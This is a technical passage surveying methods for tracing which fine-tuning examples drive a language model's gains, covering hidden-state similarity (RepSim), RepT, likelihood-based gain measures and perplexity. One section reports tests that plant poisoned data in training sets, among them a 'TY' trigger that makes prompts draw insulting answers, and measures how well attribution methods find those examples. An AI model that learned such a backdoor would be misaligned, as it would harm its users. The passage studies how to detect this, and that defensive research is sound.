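| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

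Using the right optimiser roughly doubled the correlation in these six cases. On small image classifiers, the improvement ranged from 10 per cent to fivefold or more, and was largest where both correlations were close to zero.

Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation of how the change in parameters develops, and relatively little came from rounding and other hardware effects. The approximation error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removal and the end of training. On the image classifiers, the corrected formula ranked examples almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested when only a few steps remained. Deng and colleagues also derive a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. The estimate's rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, again on image classifiers.

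The Llama rows are closest to the Vienna case, since Alpaca is a set of instructions with answers, and they are the least encouraging. A correlation of 0.276 is weak, and it comes from the better formula at a learning rate that many would consider low. Zhang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned at 0.00001. The model also has only a billion parameters, and Deng and colleagues tested nothing larger. Their results don't undermine the one-step formula as an estimate of the immediate effect of a small step. The formula becomes unreliable when it is applied to a whole run, which attributing a gain requires.

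## Ranking training examples by hidden-state similarity

Gradient scores require a backward pass for every training example, and they can still be a poor guide to an example's effect over a whole training run. RepSim uses only one factor of the one-step formula, the similarity of hidden states. It requires only one copy of the model, no gradients and no record of the training order. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found it far better than influence functions at identifying harmful training examples, but *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* found it weak at tracing invented facts.

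### The procedure

The method takes a model checkpoint, the training examples and a held-out input. It returns a ranked list of the training examples, with a score for each.

1. Run each training example through the model and keep one vector for it. Schoenegger and Roth take the final-layer hidden state of the last token that is not padding.
2. Divide each vector by its length, so that every vector has length one.
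3. Run the held-out input through the same model and treat its vector in the same way.
4. Take the inner product of the held-out vector with each training vector. Because the lengths are all one, this is the cosine.
5. Sort the training examples by this number, highest first.

Schoenegger and Roth skip step 2 and rank by the plain inner product.

Suppose the model in the Vienna case has 7 billion parameters and hidden states of 4,096 entries. At two bytes per entry, one vector takes 8 kilobytes and the vectors for all 5,000 pairs take 41 megabytes. Comparing the Vienna question with every pair takes about 20 million multiplications, far fewer than the model needs to produce one token. Step 1 takes the most compute, but it happens once per checkpoint. After that, each new question needs a single forward pass.

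A gradient method also runs the model backwards for every example, which takes about twice as long as the forward pass, and then stores or compresses a much longer vector. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the time and storage required on Llama-2-7B. Its method, representation gradient tracing (RepT), stores two vectors of hidden-state size per example.

| Method | Storage per example, LoRA | Hours, LoRA | Storage per example, full fine-tuning | Hours, full fine-tuning |
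|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | – | 20.11 | – | out of memory |
| TracIn, normalised gradients | 8 MB | 0.52 | 25.1 GB | out of memory |
| LESS | 32 KB | 0.56 | 32 KB | 140 |
| RepT | 14 KB | 0.37 | 14 KB | 0.43 |

RepSim should need about half of RepT's storage and less time because it has no backward pass. The savings are large for full fine-tuning but modest for LoRA. On a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA, RepT took 4.97 hours and LESS took 4.76.

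Vector search also works on far larger collections. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) index 11 billion chunks of pretraining text. They compress each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64 and search only the most promising parts of the index. In a test with 1,000 chunks taken from the index, the search returned the right chunk among its top ten 96.8 per cent of the time.

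### Which tokens the vector stands for

The two natural places to take the vector from a question-answer pair are the end of the question and the end of the answer. The state at the end of the question can contain the answer only to the extent that the model already predicts it. So a question-only comparison matches the Vienna question to the Budapest question without using the fact that both answers are "Danube". The state at the end of the answer can contain information about both the question and the answer.

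The derivation of the one-step formula supports using the hidden state at the end of the question. The formula uses the hidden states from which the model predicts answer tokens, and the model predicts the first answer token from the last token of the prompt. The loss doesn't score any prediction made from the last token of the whole text, and no later position depends on that token's activations. Their gradients are therefore zero at every layer, and the position contributes nothing to the gradient inner product. Its hidden state may summarise the text well, but any link between that summary and influence is indirect.

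If the comparison includes the answer, the investigator must also choose which answer to attach to the held-out input. They should use the correct answer, whose likelihood rose, to trace a gain, and the model's own text to investigate something the model wrote.

Chat formats complicate the comparison because every prompt ends with the same marker, which opens the model's turn, so the last token is identical across all examples. Its hidden state still varies between prompts because it depends on earlier tokens, but much of it may be the same for all of them.

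The main alternative to the last token is the mean over all tokens. The inner product of two mean vectors equals the average inner product over all pairs of tokens, one from each text:

$$\bar h_u\cdot \bar h_o = \frac{1}{n_u n_o}\sum_{s}\sum_{t} h_{u,s}\cdot h_{o,t}.$$

This average resembles the double sum over positions in the layer-by-layer formula, but it weights every pair of tokens equally instead of by the similarity of their backpropagated gradients. It can therefore hide a small but important match. If two texts have 20 tokens each, and one pair of tokens has a cosine of 1 while the other 399 pairs have cosines of 0.6, the average is 0.601. It would be 0.600 if all 400 pairs had cosines of 0.6.

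*Elucidating* found the same kind of dilution in gradient scores. In one of its tests, a gradient inner product that used every token recovered 1 per cent of the documents that stated a fact. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30 per cent. In Li and colleagues' tests of RepT, pooling hidden states over all tokens made the results worse. Mean pooling makes more sense when the shared property, such as subject or tone, runs through the whole text.

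These choices can change the ranking even when the overall pattern of similarity among documents stays much the same. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve attribution methods on seven LoRA-tuned models and five tasks. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as last-token and mean-pooled hidden states, tended to produce similar overall patterns, but their rankings of the training data for particular test inputs agreed only moderately.

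### Which layer

The final layer is the usual choice for comparing hidden states because its hidden state appears directly in the formula for training the output matrix. That reason doesn't apply when LoRA fine-tuning leaves the output matrix frozen, and using an inner layer may then give a better ranking.

To choose a layer, RepT measures how similar each layer's hidden states are to those of the previous layer on a small set of examples from the task. This similarity often follows a U-shape or drops sharply at the end. RepT uses the layer where it is lowest, on the theory that the model does most of its task-specific processing there, or the final layer if there is no clear minimum. The choice of layer hardly affected how well RepT found harmful training examples, though early layers did slightly worse. Layers with low similarity to their neighbours were better for finding altered facts.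 The final layer usually did well.

A developer can also choose the layer empirically, by adding training examples whose effect is known and seeing which layer ranks them highest. However, that layer may be best only for that kind of example, since a layer that is good at detecting harmful requests may not be good at matching examples about rivers.

### Dominant directions and universal neighbours

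Cosine similarity works best when the largest differences between vectors are the ones that matter, which is often not the case for hidden states. In transformers, a few entries of a hidden state are often far larger than the rest. Suppose 4,095 of a state's 4,096 entries are about 1 in size, with signs that vary from text to text, and the remaining entry is 64. That entry accounts for half of the state's squared length, so two such states that are otherwise unrelated have a cosine of about 0.5. If the entry is 32 in one of them, perhaps because that text ends in a different punctuation mark, the cosine falls to 0.32. That is a large drop for a ranking, and it is unrelated to what the texts are about.

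The common part can also be spread over many entries. Write each hidden state as $h = \mu + d$, where $\mu$ is the mean over all examples and $d$ is what is particular to the text. If $\mu$ is three times as long as $d$ and at a right angle to it, then

$$\cos(h_u,h_o) = \frac{9 + \cos(d_u,d_o)}{10}.$$

Every cosine lies between 0.8 and 1, even when the parts specific to each text point in opposite directions. Tomihari reports a mean cosine of 0.606 between distinct samples in Pythia, which suggests a milder case. If the text-specific parts were otherwise unrelated, $\mu$ would account for about 61 per cent of the squared length.

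Centring the vectors, by subtracting $\mu$ from each before comparing them, removes this common part. It also helps against hubs, which are training examples that turn up as near neighbours of almost everything. In the following table, the mean is (3, 0, 0) and the held-out state is (3, 1, 0).

| Training example | State | Inner product | Cosine | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, related to the held-out input | (3, 1, 1.73) | 10 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
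| E, close to the mean | (3, 0, 0.2) | 9 | 0.95 | 0 |
| F, long vector along the mean | (4.5, 0, 0) | 13.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

Only D shares specific content with the held-out input, yet it ranks last by cosine. E ranks above D because E has so little specific content. Unrelated content makes a vector longer without adding to the inner product, which lowers the cosine, so the most generic example has a relatively high cosine with every input. The inner product doesn't have this bias, but it favours examples with long vectors, such as F. The problem can get worse with many thousands of dimensions, because the specific parts of most pairs of texts are nearly at right angles and so do little to distinguish the candidates.

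Hubs are easy to detect by counting the top-ten lists in which each training example appears. If 1,000 held-out inputs each have a top-ten list drawn from 5,000 training examples, an example appears in two lists on average, so one that appears in 600 is a hub. One remedy is to subtract each training example's average score over all the held-out inputs. For inner products, this is the same as centring the held-out vectors. Whitening is a stronger remedy that also rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. An influence function restricted to the output matrix has a similar effect, because the inverse curvature gives less weight to directions that many hidden states share.

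But centring discards information. The one-step formula uses the raw inner product, which includes the part common to all hidden states. Through that part, an update on any training example affects every input, which could be how a few hundred short answers teach the model to answer briefly. A hub may be an artefact of geometry or an example that helped everywhere. Centred similarity is better suited to finding what was special about the Budapest pair for the Vienna question than to finding where the whole gain came from.

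In many models, cosine and inner product rank examples in nearly the same way, because a normalising step after the last layer brings the lengths of the final states close together. Li and colleagues got good results with either measure for RepT. The choice mattered much more for parameter gradients, because shorter responses produced longer gradient vectors.

### The model's own states or an external embedding model

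An embedding model is a network trained to turn texts into vectors that are more similar when the texts are closer in meaning. It can replace the fine-tuned model in every step of RepSim. Schoenegger and Roth include two, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which they chose based on the models' results on a standard benchmark.

Such a model is trained directly to produce useful similarities, unlike an ordinary language model, and one set of its vectors can be used for any number of fine-tuned models. But because the vectors are the same for all of those models, the ranking can't depend on what any of them learned. If a developer fine-tunes two different base models on the same 5,000 pairs, and only one of them improves on the Vienna question, an external model gives the same neighbours for both.

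This makes an external model a useful control. If it finds the planted examples in a test as well as the model's own hidden states do, the test shows only that the text of those examples resembles the held-out input. Evidence about the model's own representation has to come from cases where the two rankings differ, which seem to be common. Schoenegger and Roth compared families of methods, including hidden states, external embeddings, gradients and word overlap. Agreement between the families was low overall and depended heavily on the task, but was stable across models. Where they agreed, it was partly because of shared wording and quirks of the prompt format.

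Sun and colleagues take a middle course and train an encoder so that its similarities predict the results of retraining.

### What fine-tuning does to the space

RepSim can run on the base model, the fine-tuned model or any checkpoint between them. The choice matters only if fine-tuning changes the hidden states appreciably, and judged by average cosine similarity, it seems to change them little. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned all the parameters of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: logical inference, arithmetic problems, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Chopra then compared the hidden states of held-out texts before and after fine-tuning at three layers, and the average cosine similarity was at least 0.96 in every case.

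Chopra also made the same comparison with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a token's hidden state as a weighted sum of a few active directions from a large dictionary. Many directions correspond to something a person can describe, such as legal disclaimers or bullet points. The hidden states had 1,152 entries, and the largest dictionary had 262,144 directions. Chopra used autoencoders that Google had trained on the original model and did not train them further. The active directions changed far more than the raw hidden states did.

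| Fine-tuning task | Examples seen | Raw states, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Raw states, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic problems | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

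The two results are compatible because a large common part can hide a big change in the particular part. If the common part is 4.9 times as long as the particular part, and fine-tuning rotates the particular part by 90°, the cosine between the old and new states is still 0.96. The figures for the features may instead overstate the change. An autoencoder sets weak features to zero, so a small shift in the hidden state can switch features on or off. It also fits a fine-tuned model less well than the model it was trained on. A feature cosine of 0.557 therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning rewrote nearly half of what the model represents.

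Even taken at face value, a cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, which is large enough to change the ranking. Two training examples with cosines of 0.65 and 0.60 to the held-out input differ by less than 4 degrees in their angle to it, so 16-degree movements could easily swap them. Conversely, if fine-tuning rotated every hidden state in the same way, each would move far, but the similarities between examples would stay the same. RepSim's ranking depends on how the examples' hidden states move relative to one another, which Chopra did not measure.

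*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) examined relations between examples in BERT, an older language model. It grouped words by their correct label, such as noun or verb, and measured the distance between every two groups, separately for the training set and the test set. It then correlated the two lists of distances. In one small version of BERT, fine-tuning lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.72 for parts of speech, and from 0.82 to 0.44 for the functions of prepositions, so the groups were arranged less similarly in the two sets than before. Accuracy mostly improved, but on the preposition task it fell slightly, from 86.3 to 85.1 per cent.

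Fine-tuning also drew examples with the same label together. In the smallest model, Zhou and Srikumar needed 3,936 clusters to separate the parts of speech before fine-tuning, and 20 afterwards. If something similar happens in a question-answering model, similarity after fine-tuning will depend more on whether two questions call for the same kind of answer, and less on finer differences in content. This is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 110 million parameters. The drift between training and held-out examples concerns distances between whole groups, so it doesn't show that individual test examples end up with the wrong neighbours. It may still matter for RepSim, which always compares a held-out input with training examples.

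RepSim usually uses a layer near the output, where the choice of checkpoint probably matters most. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured representations before and after fine-tuning in 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, representations changed more in layers closer to the output. The final layer accounted for 42 per cent of the total change in BERT-base and 99 per cent in GPT-2. The pattern arises partly because later layers receive larger updates. When Billa made every layer's update the same size relative to its weights, the pattern disappeared in a small Pythia model trained on ordinary text prediction, but became stronger in GPT-2.

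The base model's hidden states show which examples the model already treated as similar when fine-tuning began. They are a good choice because most residuals are large at that stage and much of the learning is still to come. But they can miss similarities that the model learned only from the fine-tuning data. Suppose some training prompts begin with a meaningless code word that always leads to an insult. The code word gives the base model no basis for placing those prompts close together, but the fine-tuned model places them close because it now responds to all of them in the same way. However, similarity after fine-tuning is partly a product of the training it is supposed to explain, and two examples can end up close because the model learned from a third to treat them alike.

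It makes sense to compute both rankings, since a second set of vectors takes only one more forward pass per example. A training example near the Vienna question in both is a stronger candidate than one near it in only one ranking. If some examples become neighbours only after fine-tuning, the next step is to check what they have in common.

Sparse features could help with that check because each matching feature comes with a description, such as "rivers" or "one-word answers". They also reduce the weight of what all texts have in common. An autoencoder trained on the base model is safer to use on the base checkpoint, because on the fine-tuned model it will mix real changes with its own errors.

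### Representation gradient tracing

RepSim can't distinguish a similar question with the same answer from one with a different answer. RepT also uses the gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden state, which restores some of the missing information about the answer. Moving the state against this gradient makes the correct next token more likely. At the final layer, the gradient is $-W^\top r$, the residual passed back through the output matrix.

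For each example $z$, RepT joins two vectors end to end: the hidden state $H$ of the last prompt token and the gradient $g$ at the first response token, both from the chosen layer. The score is the cosine of the joined vectors:

$$s(u,o) = \cos\big([H_u ; g_u],\,[H_o ; g_o]\big).$$

The inner product of two joined vectors is $H_u\cdot H_o + g_u\cdot g_o$, so RepT adds the two similarities, while the one-step formula multiplies them. The three training examples from the earlier worked case show the effect of this difference, if we assume for simplicity that the gradient is the negative of the residual.

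| Training example | Effect on held-out input (nats) | RepSim | RepT | RepT, hidden states ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.051 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| B | −0.062 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| C | +0.002 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

RepT clearly improves the ranking by moving A to the top and the harmful B to the bottom. But C, which had almost no effect, still scores nearly as high as A because RepT adds the two parts of the score. Multiplying them would bring C's score close to zero, since its residual is tiny. The ranking also depends on the relative size of the two parts. If the hidden states were ten times as long, the gradients would barely affect the scores and the ranking would revert to that of RepSim. RepT's definition does not rescale the two parts to a common length, so the balance between them varies from model to model. In practice the gradient evidently did affect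 the scores, since Li and colleagues found that the two parts together identified harmful examples better than either did alone.

The gradients also give a score for each token of a training example. RepT scales the gradient at every position to length one, sums the scaled gradients over the held-out response, and takes the inner product of that sum with each position's scaled gradient in the training example:

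$$s_t(u,o) = \Big(\sum_i \hat g_{o,i}\Big)\cdot \hat g_{u,t}.$$

One backward pass per example supplies all the gradients. Li and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to call silver "Na", the symbol for sodium. The model answered "Na" when asked which element has atomic number 47. The highest-scoring token in the training examples was also "Na", for example in an answer about the metal of an ancient Roman coin.

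Scaling the gradient to length one removes the size of the residual. For a token the model has already learned, the raw gradient is close to zero, but its direction still reflects what the model learned from that token. *Elucidating* similarly corrects parameter gradients by dividing out the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. In the test mentioned above, this correction and counting only the top ten tokens together raised the share of correct documents found from 1 to 100 per cent. Such a correction is useful for finding a text that states a fact, but less useful for predicting the effect of training on that text again, which would be small.

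Li and colleagues tested the ranking of whole examples on three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA. They mixed planted examples into ordinary instructions and counted how many of the 100 top-ranked training examples for each test input were planted. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| Planted examples | Share of training set | RepT | Best gradient method |
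|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 5% | 0.98–1.00 | 0.43–0.56 |
| Prompts that start with the trigger "TY", with insulting answers | 5% | 1.00 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Facts about silver, with "Na" in the answer | 10% | 0.94–0.98 | 0.39–0.53 |
| Facts about Canada, with "Korea" in the answer | 10% | 0.88–0.92 | 0.34–0.45 |

RepT beat the gradient methods by very large margins. On the trigger task, those methods did little better than picking examples at random. But the planted examples are easy to spot by their wording. Every poisoned prompt starts with "TY", and the altered answers name the wrong element or country. A plain word search might have found most of them, and Li and colleagues compared RepT only with six gradient methods, so it is hard to say how much of the result needed the model's hidden states.

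The tests also count any planted example as a correct hit. That is reasonable for finding contaminated data, because the planted examples together raised the share of triggered prompts that drew an insult from zero to over 99 per cent. But counting hits this way doesn't show that the top-ranked example mattered more than the hundredth. Li and colleagues note that they tested behaviour traceable to distinct examples, and that subtler biases built up from very many examples need further work.

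### Similarity without a causal claim

Madsen and colleagues' language model, Steerling-8B, comes with a tool that retrieves training text for each passage the model generates. They define this kind of attribution as returning the training texts whose representations are most similar to that of the output, and call the result "representational provenance". They state that they do not claim it measures influence, which would require estimating what retraining would do.

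Madsen and colleagues require similarity scores to reflect the model's actual representation, not a metric imposed from outside. On this view, a score is wrong only if it does not match how the model represents the examples. They note that the scores automatically meet this requirement if the encoder used for retrieval also feeds the model's predictions.

Steerling's retrieval tool does not meet that condition. Its index holds vectors from a separate embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters. To search it, the tool averages Steerling's hidden states over a passage and passes the average through a small network trained to predict the embedding model's vector for that passage. The more accurate this network is, the closer the search results are to those of the embedding model alone. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity scores do not come from Steerling's own computation,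 and describe the method as retrieval by approximate semantic similarity. But they also call it a scalable proxy for influence, which is a causal claim that would need its own evidence.

Their position is sound within its limits, but the word "provenance" could mislead readers. It ordinarily means where something came from, and Madsen and colleagues want users to be able to answer the question "Where is the output coming from?" A list of similar texts can't answer that, because the model might have produced the same passage without any of them. For example, it might have known about the Danube before fine-tuning.

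A list of training examples ranked by similarity is still useful without evidence that those examples caused the model's answer. It can turn up documents that confirm or contradict the answer. A developer who finds one mislabelled pair can use the list to find others like it, and correct them all without knowing how much each one affected the model. The list can also show that a supposedly held-out question has a near-copy in the training data, in which case the model's gain on that question is weak evidence of generalisation.

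Similarity can also reduce the number of fine-tuning runs needed for causal tests. Testing each of the 5,000 pairs separately, with twelve runs per pair, would take 60,000 runs. Instead, the developer can remove the 50 pairs nearest to the Vienna question and fine-tune again, then do the same with 50 pairs picked at random. With twelve runs for each of these and twelve on the full data, this takes 36 runs. If the gain shrinks much more without the nearest 50 than without the random 50, the nearest 50 contributed to it as a group. If it doesn't, either the gain didn't come from them, or the model learned the same thing from the remaining 4,950 pairs.

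## Measuring gains and example value with likelihoods

An experiment that removes training pairs and fine-tunes again compares the gains with and without those pairs, so its result depends on how the developer measures gains. The developer can use likelihoods to measure gains and also to score the training examples, often without computing a separate gradient for each one.

### Measuring the gain

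The total gain on an answer depends on which tokens are counted. A chat model closes each answer with an end token. Suppose the base model would usually go on to explain its answer, and fine-tuning on short answers raises the probability of the end token after "Danube" from 0.05 to 0.9. That token contributes 2.89 nats, about twice the 1.39 nats from the name. If the developer includes it, two-thirds of the total gain comes from the model being more likely to stop after the name. It is safest to check each token's contribution before adding them up.

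Averaging gains over several questions also requires choosing whether to weight tokens or answers equally. Say a two-token answer gains 1.39 nats and a fifty-token answer gains 5. Dividing the total gain by the total number of tokens gives 0.12 nats per token, which mostly reflects the long answer. Computing the gain per token for each answer and then averaging the two results gives 0.40, which mostly reflects the short one. Either method is valid, but the choice can change how training examples rank.

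The gain also cannot exceed the loss before fine-tuning. The Vienna question started with a loss of 2.30 nats and gained 1.39, while a question whose answer already had a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 nats. A small gain may therefore mean only that there was little left to learn, which is one reason some attribution methods use log-odds to correct for the starting probability.

A large change in the model's predictions doesn't guarantee a large gain either. Chlon and Huang split the gain on a single token into two parts. If training changes the logits by $\Delta z$ and the probabilities from $p$ to $p'$, the correct token $y$ gains

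$$\log\frac{p'_y}{p_y} = \Big(\Delta z_y - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\Big) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p').$$

The bracket is how much the correct token's logit rose compared with the average logit. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and grows with the size of the change. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first is correct. Raising only its logit by 2 gives a gain of 1.60 − 0.42 = 1.18 nats. Raising the second token's logit by 2 as well gives only 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 nats. Fine-tuning that made every river name more likely would similarly limit the gain on "Danube", because "Rhine" would rise with it.

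Accuracy can miss such changes, and it can even move in the opposite direction from the gain. For example, a model might be tested on ten questions with two possible answers each. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.4 to 0.6 on nine questions and falls from 0.1 to 0.001 on the tenth, accuracy goes from 0 to 90 per cent, yet the average gain is −0.10 nats because the one large drop outweighs the nine smaller rises. Chlon and Huang found a real case of accuracy and likelihood disagreeing when they compared two methods for classifying rows of a table: TabPFN, a transformer that reads labelled rows as context, and XGBoost, which fits decision trees to the same rows. On a data set of speech sounds, TabPFN had the lower loss, at 0.61 bits per label against 0.81, but XGBoost was slightly more accurate.

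Likelihoods can also make a model look better than its generated answers would. The usual calculation gives the model the correct earlier tokens, so "ube" can have a high probability after "Dan" even if the model almost never writes "Dan". The developer also needs to generate answers to support a claim about what the model will do.

The number of held-out questions this takes depends on how much the gains vary. Chlon and Huang designed a test that a researcher can check after every question and stop at any time, with the risk of naming the wrong winner kept below 5 per cent. In simulations with an average difference of 0.5 bits per question, the test took a median of 127 questions to find the better of two models.

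### Information, format and decoding loss

An average gain can come from facts, from format, or from both. Chlon and Huang give an exact formula that separates these contributions. Let $Q$ be the answer to a held-out question, $Z$ the fine-tuned weights, $P^*$ the true distribution, $p_0$ the base model's predictions and $p_Z$ those of the fine-tuned model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] = I(Q;Z) + \mathrm{KL}(P^*_Q\,\|\,p_0) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(P^*_{Q\mid Z}\,\|\,p_Z).$$

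$I(Q;Z)$ is the information about the answer stored in the weights, measured by how much the weights would help an ideal predictor. The next term is what the model can gain by correcting its prior, its general expectations about what answers look like. The last term, the decoding loss, is how far the model's predictions fall short of the best ones possible from its weights.

Consider questions about whether the river in an invented town flows north or south, with both equally likely. The base model starts half of its answers with "The" and divides the rest evenly, so "north" and "south" each have a probability of 0.25. An ideal predictor given only the answer format would assign each direction 0.5, so correcting the prior gains 1 bit. Here are three possible results of fine-tuning, in bits.

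| Result of fine-tuning | Information stored | Prior correction | Decoding loss | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights hold the direction; correct answer gets 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| Format only; each direction gets 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Format only; "north" always gets 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The middle row shows how data with no information about a town can still help with questions about it. Fine-tuning on other towns teaches the model to answer with a direction, which doubles the probability of the correct answer. Accuracy would also rise, from zero to about half, because the base model's most likely first word was "The" rather than a direction. The expected gain from data with no information about the query is at most the prior correction. Chlon and Huang use this to explain an earlier finding that example answers in a prompt help even when their labels are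 random, since the examples still show the format, the set of possible labels and the subject area.

The proof starts from the gain, which is the logarithm of $p_Z(Q)/p_0(Q)$. Multiplying and dividing this ratio by the true probabilities $P^*(Q\mid Z)$ and $P^*(Q)$ splits it into three ratios, and the averages of their logarithms are the three terms. The formula therefore holds for any model, provided the held-out answers could influence the weights only through the training data. Choosing a checkpoint by its score on those answers would break this condition.

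The contribution of each term varies a lot. In one experiment, a small transformer fine-tuned on 1,024 examples of a regression task gained 10.7 bits on a block of 16 new examples. The prior correction accounted for only 0.37 bits, so nearly all the gain came from information about the task. In another, GPT-2 was either given four passages of Shakespeare in its prompt or trained on them. Training did better than prompting on held-out passages by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. The prompt contained the full passages, so the advantage couldn't come from storing more information. Chlon and Huang attribute it to prior correction that prompting had left unused.

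For the Vienna question, the formula is more useful for reasoning than for measurement, because it describes averages over many data sets and questions, and its separate terms require the true distribution, which is known only in designed tasks. The Danube also flows through Vienna whatever the training data contain, so if the true distribution gives "Danube" a probability of 1, the data have no uncertainty to resolve, and the formula counts learning this fact as correcting the prior. To separate facts from format, a researcher has to treat the answer as unknown, for example by inventing towns and assigning their rivers' directions at random.

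Chlon and Huang also relate the gain to what the model learns about its own training data. If training proceeds in very small steps, each nat removed from the training loss adds $r$ nats to the held-out gain, where

$$r = \frac{g_o\cdot g_D}{g_D\cdot g_D},$$

and $g_o$ and $g_D$ are the gradients for the held-out answer and the whole training set. If the total training loss fell by 8,000 nats while the Vienna question gained 1.39, the average $r$ was about 0.00017. For a given range of $r$, the possible gain is therefore limited by how much training loss there was to remove. This suggests that text the base model already predicts well should teach it little, but the largest experiment on the question points the other way.

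### The base model's perplexity on the training data

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss per token, so a mean loss of 2.30 nats gives a perplexity of 10. To score training examples this way, a developer runs each one through the base model once, before fine-tuning. The method uses no held-out inputs, so it takes very little compute, but it also gives an example the same score for every question.

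*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape ...* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a training set's perplexity predicts how much a model improves when fine-tuned on it. The study included 1,070 fine-tuning runs on 12 base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The ten training sets covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks, and 12 benchmarks measured the results. The main comparison used 1,000 examples from each training set and the ten models with consistent evaluations. For many models and tasks, training sets with lower perplexity clearly led to larger improvements.

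Text similarity predicted much less. Harada and colleagues compared each training set with each benchmark using BERTScore, which matches words by their vectors in an older language model. The correlation between this score and the average improvement was 0.112, which was not statistically significant. Ten training sets and 12 benchmarks give only 120 pairs, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.18 to be significant, and the test could have missed a modest relation. The result is also weak evidence about RepSim, because BERTScore doesn't use the fine-tuned model's hidden states and the study compared whole data sets.

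The content of the training data mattered in some cases. Mathematics data helped most on mathematics benchmarks, and code data helped with coding. The datasets from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, made most results worse but improved those on Natural Questions, a benchmark whose training questions are part of FLAN.

With only ten training sets, it is hard to separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of their other differences. Alpaca and UltraChat, which gave the most consistent improvements, consist largely of text written by language models. Examples in the FLAN knowledge set average about 22 words, compared with 397 in UltraChat. Low perplexity may partly reflect fluent, fully written-out answers, which several of the benchmarks reward.

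Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that such data do little to disturb the model's existing abilities. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three kinds of solutions to mathematics problems: bare answers, reasoning written by GPT-4o, and correct reasoning from a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning. The last kind had lower perplexity under the base model than GPT-4o's reasoning.

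| Training data | New mathematics test | GSM8K (school mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.1 | 90.1 | 80.6 |
| Bare answers | 30.3 | 21.8 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o's reasoning | 45.0 | 85.8 | 64.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 53.4 | 90.3 | 80.0 |

The model learned the most from its own reasoning, and training on it caused almost no losses elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues explain the small losses by the symmetry of one-step influence. If learning its existing skills made this reasoning more likely, training on the reasoning should support those skills in return. This explanation depends on the kernel staying stable, and on the low perplexity coming from those skills rather than from something else in pretraining. It still helps reconcile the two findings, because a benchmark average combines gains and losses. Low-perplexity data can raise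 the average by causing smaller losses, even if it contains less that is new.

Low perplexity is not always better. In an earlier study, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by how often the base model, PaLM 2-S, could already answer them. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of four example questions, taking its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. They counted a question as unknown if the correct answer never appeared. The model learned unknown examples much more slowly than the others.

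Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference when training stopped at the best validation accuracy, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, but after 50 epochs these examples did clear harm. A regression across the runs estimated test accuracy as 36.9 points, plus 7.3 times the share of the training set made up of known examples the model had fitted, minus 8.3 times the share made up of unknown examples it had fitted.

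But training on the most familiar examples helped less than training on somewhat less familiar ones. With the best stopping point, test accuracy was 40.5 per cent after training only on questions the base model always answered correctly, and 43.6 per cent after training only on those it sometimes got right. This fits the one-step formula, in which a fact the model already predicts with near certainty leaves almost no residual to learn from. An example's perplexity can be too low as well as too high for it to be useful, and perplexity can't identify which of two equally familiar examples helped with the Vienna question.

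### In-context probing

In-context probing again uses the held-out question. The researcher puts an example in the prompt, instead of training on it, and checks whether the correct answer to the question becomes more likely. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024) study this procedure in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*.

1. Compute the log-likelihood of the held-out answer after its question alone.
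2. Put one training example, with its answer, before the question and compute the log-likelihood again.
3. Subtract the first number from the second.
4. For a set of held-out questions, score the training example by the share of questions on which the difference is positive.

If the Budapest pair in the prompt raises the probability of "Danube" from 0.1 to 0.35, the log-probability increases by 1.25 nats. Step 4 would record only that the change was positive. Keeping the size of the change makes more sense when tracing one particular gain.

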